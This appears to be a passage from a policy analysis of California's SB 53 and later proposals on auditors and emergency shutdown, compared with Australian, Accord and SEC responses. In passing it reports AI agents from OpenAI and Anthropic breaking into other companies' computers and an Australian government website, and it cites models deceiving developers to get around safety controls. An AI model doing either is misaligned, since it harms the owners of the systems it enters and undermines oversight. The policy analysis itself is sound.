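The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), described its approach as "trust but verify". SB 53 left out the outside evaluators who would have done much of the verification. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, predicted that audit provisions could return under the next governor.

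ZwillGen, a law firm, says that SB 53 draws extensively on the group's recommendations, and the table supports this. But the legislature had already passed a stronger bill, so the group didn't create the demand for a law. It seems to have helped identify which parts Governor Newsom would sign. Newsom had also convened the group, so its advice and the law could both partly reflect what he already wanted.

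Companies were divided over SB 53. A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) lists Anthropic in support, two trade groups in opposition, and three more opposed unless the bill was amended. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so its support fits the idea that companies that already comply want a law for everyone. But OpenAI had also published a framework, and Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI had concerns about the bill.

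### What SB 53 requires

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out its terms. It applies to developers that have trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must:

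- publish a framework that explains how it uses national and international standards, sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and reduces that risk;
- review the framework at least once a year;
- publish a report on each new frontier model before release, with the results of its safety assessments;
- send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
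- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury.

The first of these duties closely resembles the promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024, but a large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to a later California Assembly analysis. In 2026, a company that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law as well as its promise. This is the best evidence in AI that a voluntary commitment can become a legal duty.

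The state still lets each company decide what its framework promises, so a cautious company takes on more legal risk than a careless one. The duty to explain how a framework uses outside standards partly offsets this. If an advisory body publishes a good standard that becomes nationally or internationally recognised, large developers will have to explain how their frameworks use it, which is close to a "comply or explain" rule.

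The penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. The threshold for reporting incidents is high. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the incident meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, as happened in 2026, might not count.

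### Carnegie's account of the first year

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, is the fullest early account of SB 53. It presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 requires companies to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. It has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

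The paper calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but argues that it is not enough. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, ensure that the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Officials still have to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort through incident reports.

Many of the people involved have a stake in the answer. Cuéllar, one of the writers, had co-led the working group that proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the working group's report, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. He and another of the Carnegie writers had praised SB 53 as "a blueprint for evidence-generating transparency measures" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer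 and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Michael Chen now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has moved to OpenAI.

Carnegie discloses the job changes, and few people understand the law better than those who helped to design it. Its criticisms of SB 53 are more convincing because they come from supporters. But its favourable view of "trust but verify" shouldn't count as independent confirmation that the approach works. The report's stated aim is to guide the law's implementation. One year is also too short to show whether the law has made models safer.

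### New rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that begin to supply the missing verification. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they sell or conduct certain AI audits, and SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations" with a government credential.

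AB 1405 sets rules on several independence questions that the Accord leaves open. Auditors can't take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

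Neither law makes an AI company hire an auditor. A company may still want one, because an audit can help reduce its liability if its model causes harm. AB 1405 covers only audits of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so it might not cover an auditor who checked only the Accord's voluntary controls. The registration rule doesn't start until 2029.

### The November recommendations

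Nine days later, after the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to bring forward some of the new laws' deadlines by about a year. He also asked for advice on outside evaluators and emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he had vetoed some of these measures two years earlier.

The resulting report is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it on the 18th. State agencies wrote it with advice from four outside experts. Besides recommending that the state set baseline standards, they proposed that California should:

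- license the verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise;
- consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose their own;
- cut the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours;
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees;
- allow government limits on the use of AI to design AI.

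These details come from CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The testimony is a strong argument for letting the state assign auditors, especially because METR depends on the present arrangement.

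Officials could also order a company to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or loss of control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would take effect first. The verification organisations would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California's powers would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant.

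All of this needs legislation. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will soon replace Newsom. Mandatory outside audits have gone from a bill in 2024 to a recommendation in 2025, a voluntary scheme in 2026 and another recommendation two months later. The working group can't have caused the original veto, because Newsom convened it afterwards. But it may have made the delay easier to defend, since a governor who has appointed experts can say he is dealing with the problem.

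### Australia, the Accord and the SEC

Australia moved faster. A parliamentary committee on AI sent the prime minister a letter with its early advice on 12 October 2026, and on 10 November the government announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier AI companies, including security controls, independent evaluation, rapid incident reporting and a published safety framework. Each duty reflects a recommendation in the committee's letter. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties".

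OpenAI's agents had recently broken into an Australian government health website, which gave the government a reason to act. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into that incident on the same day. So far it has published a plan but no draft law. It hasn't said which companies the law would cover, how large the penalties would be or when the duties would start. The announcement also leaves out the committee's proposal to limit how the government can use information companies volunteer about their own incidents. Without that protection, companies may report as little as they can.

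The Accord could support either the view that voluntary standards lead to binding law or the view that they delay it. It says that it "may make sense to codify" its measures, and Congress could use them as the basis for a law. But Eastland describes the agreement as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. The Accord will look like a first draft if Congress acts, but critics will call it a delaying tactic if Congress doesn't, even though Congress might have done nothing anyway.

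Advice to the SEC, the federal securities regulator, on AI disclosure has had no effect. On 4 December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that listed companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their business. The committee cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies regard AI as a material risk but only 15% disclose anything about board oversight of it.

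SEC chairman Paul Atkins urged the agency to "resist the temptation" to write detailed disclosure rules for every new thing that affects a business. Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned whether the rules should force companies to conform when they use AI in such different ways. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the SEC was unlikely to act. The agency had already withdrawn other proposals on AI that year.

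### Why did some advice succeed?

| Advice | Who gave it | Position of those who could act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Experts the governor convened | The governor wanted a milder bill than the one he had vetoed | SB 53, without mandatory audits |
| California, November 2026 | State agencies and four experts | The governor supported it after the hacks | No bill by early December |
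| Australia, October 2026 | A committee of parliament | The government wanted to act after a hack | A plan to legislate |
| The Accord, September 2026 | The companies and the White House | The president preferred companies to police themselves | No legislation |
| SEC, December 2025 | A standing advisory committee | The chairman opposed detailed rules | A cool response |

The clearest difference between these cases is whether someone with power wanted the advice. Newsom had promised an alternative to the bill he vetoed, and Australia's government had to respond to an attack on one of its websites. The SEC's committee advised a chairman who disliked detailed disclosure rules. The quality of the drafting explains less, since the committee's recommendations were fairly specific and modest but still didn't persuade the chairman.

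An incident clearly helps get binding law passed. Congress, for example, required positive train control on the railways only after the Chatsworth crash. But an incident isn't always necessary, since California passed SB 53 before the hacks of 2026. SB 53 also added little burden for the leading developers, which had already promised to publish frameworks. The parts of the 2025 advice that would have let outsiders inspect the developers took longer and are still mostly voluntary.

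Five cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. Even if the only possible causes were a willing politician, a recent incident and a low cost to companies, each could be present or absent, giving eight combinations, so at least three would have no example. The cases also overlap, since two come from the same state and governor, and California and Australia were both reacting to OpenAI's agents in the autumn of 2026. Nobody can observe what California would have done if the companies had made no promises in 2023 and 2024.

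The two theories may also describe different stages of the same process. A voluntary standard could reduce the demand for law before an incident, then give legislators a ready text to adopt after one. Researchers could test this by comparing many legislatures over several years to see whether those with a voluntary standard were slower to act before an incident but faster afterwards. They could also check lobbying records. If companies regularly cite a voluntary standard when they oppose bills, that would be more direct evidence of delay than the absence of a law. Maxwell and colleagues mention a similar case from the chemical industry, in which Union Carbide reportedly used its membership of Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.
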